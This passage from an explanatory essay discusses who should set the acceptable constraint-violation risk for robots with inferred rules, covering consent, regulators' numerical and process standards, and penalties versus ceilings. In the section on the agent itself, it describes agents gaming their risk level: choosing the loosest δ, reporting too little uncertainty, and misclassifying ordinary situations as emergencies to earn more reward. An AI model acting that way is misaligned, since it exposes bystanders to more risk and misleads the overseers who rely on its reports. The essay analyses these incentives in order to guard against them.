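Weighing the benefits can expose people to more risk because the operator earns more. Suppose an engineer assigns a 75-point penalty to a crossing, which makes 1% the best risk level for the robot near the edge. If the robot's work becomes twice as valuable, the best level rises to 2.2%, more than doubling the risk to the people below. In slides published by his university, KTH, Hansson calls it a myth that decisions should weigh total risks against total benefits. He also rejects the idea that experts rather than laypeople should make these decisions.

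Asking everyone for consent doesn't settle the risk level either. If each of the ten drivers in the simulator had a veto, every car would have to keep about 25 m away, the distance the most cautious driver chose. Using the median driver's preference would override nearly half of the drivers.

A wrongly inferred rule also concentrates the harm on a few people. Say a robot makes 100 trips in each of 1,000 buildings and has inferred the edge wrongly in 1% of them. If nobody intervenes, ten buildings have 100 crossings each and the others have none. The people exposed could reasonably demand a stricter level than for random slips, or at least a rule that stops the robot after its first crossing.

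They may also doubt the engineer's figures. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* argues that for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. A resident who thinks there is a 50% chance that the robot's posterior is overconfident, as in the earlier example, should expect crossings in 3.5% of buildings when the stated level is 1%. That resident could reject the 1% figure without misunderstanding probability.

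### Regulators

Regulators can represent people who never get to choose, and can apply one standard to competing firms. Existing rules take quite different forms.

| Rule | What it requires | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation guidance for large aeroplanes | Each catastrophic failure condition has a probability below one in a billion per flight hour | Number |
| UK Health and Safety Executive | A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public is normally unacceptable; below 1 in a million it is broadly acceptable | Numbers, with a process in between |
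| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | Comparison |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems must reduce risks until the remaining risk is acceptable | Process |

The aviation figure comes from a rough calculation. Past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth due to failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators allowed one accident of this kind per ten million hours, assumed about 100 possible catastrophic failures per aircraft, and divided the allowance equally among them. Confirming the resulting figure by testing would take about three billion flight hours without a failure. Manufacturers therefore rely largely on analysis and on the failure rates of parts, but an inferred rule has no comparable record of failures.

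To turn one of the Health and Safety Executive's limits into a violation rate, an engineer needs to know who is exposed and how badly violations hurt them. Suppose a robot makes 100 trips a year above the same person, and one in a hundred crossings of the edge would kill that person. A yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 then corresponds to crossing the edge on one trip in 10,000. If the edge is inferred, the regulator would also have to decide whether the limit applies to the average building or to each one.

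The UK's standard for automated vehicles doesn't set a number, but someone still has to measure how often careful and competent drivers break the rule in question. The EU's requirement leaves more to the provider, which has to justify its judgement and document its reasoning. That requirement doesn't apply yet: according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Cars largely fall under separate EU rules on vehicle approval.

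A numerical limit is easier to check and leaves firms less room to argue, but it can be wrong for a new technology. A required process can be adapted to each case, but two firms can follow it carefully and end up with very different risk levels. None of the four rules includes a posterior over constraints, so a firm could satisfy its planner's δ and still violate the rule, or the reverse.

### The agent itself

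Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues write that "humans and/or agents" can choose constraints to suit their risk profiles. An agent could respond faster than a person when conditions change, for example by becoming more cautious when fog makes its sensors unreliable.

The agent would also gain by being less cautious. The robot near the edge earns 2.09 more points per run at 10% than at 1%. If it can choose δ and its only objective is distance, it will choose the loosest level available, and the constraint will have no effect. Adding a penalty for crossings fixes this, but whoever sets the penalty then in effect sets the risk level. With a penalty of 100 points, for example, the robot chooses 0.7%.

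Fixing δ doesn't remove the incentive if the agent also estimates the posterior. As the earlier example of a halved spread showed, a robot that reports too little uncertainty can drive 2.3 m further at the same stated risk level. This can happen unintentionally. If engineers train several models and keep the one that earns the most reward at δ = 1%, they will tend to select an overconfident one. Someone who doesn't benefit from the extra reward should therefore check the posterior.

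One compromise would let the agent tighten the level without permission but never loosen it, although tightening can also backfire, as in the two-route example with the wrong posterior. People could instead fix levels in advance for different situations, such as 1% normally and 5% when carrying a patient to hospital. The agent would then only have to recognise the situation, but a reward for speed would still encourage it to classify ordinary situations as emergencies.

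### Setting a level, a price or a choice of policies

Whoever decides can set δ directly, or they can set a penalty for violations and let the planner work out δ. The two approaches give different results when the robot's knowledge improves. When new demonstrations halve the spread of its posterior, fixing δ at 1% lets the robot drive 2.3 m further but makes the people below no safer, so the operator gets all the benefit. If the penalty is fixed at 75 points instead, the robot drives 2.0 m further and its nominal risk falls to 0.46%, so the operator and the people at risk share the benefit.

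A ceiling on risk and a penalty can also work together, as in the Health and Safety Executive's approach. Between the regulator's upper and lower limits, a firm must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The robot could have a ceiling of 1% and a penalty of 300 points. With the penalty alone, its best risk level is 0.2%. If its work became ten times as valuable, that level would rise to 2.9%, but the ceiling would hold it at 1%.

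A third approach shows people the tradeoff between return and risk and lets them pick a point on it, as Brown and colleagues' plots would allow. A resident could compare a robot that stops at 5.35 m and crosses the edge in one building in 100 with one that stops at 3.82 m and crosses it in one in 1,000, without knowing what a quantile is. The display should use measured violation rates where they exist, since the overconfident robot's real rates would be about 6% and 2%.

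No published study appears to have tested how people choose a risk level for an agent with an inferred constraint. Research on simpler choices suggests that people will care what kind of uncertainty is involved. Singh and colleagues describe the Ellsberg paradox, in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to draw from the urn with the known mixture when red wins $10 and also when black does, and no single belief about the unknown urn explains both choices.

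A planner that averages over its posterior treats a 1% chance that it has the rule wrong the same as a 1% chance that a wheel slips. People who dislike unknown odds may accept the wheel risk but not the rule risk, so a level they chose for one shouldn't automatically apply to the other. Whoever draws up the options also influences the choice, because people can't pick 0.1% if the lowest option shown is 1%.
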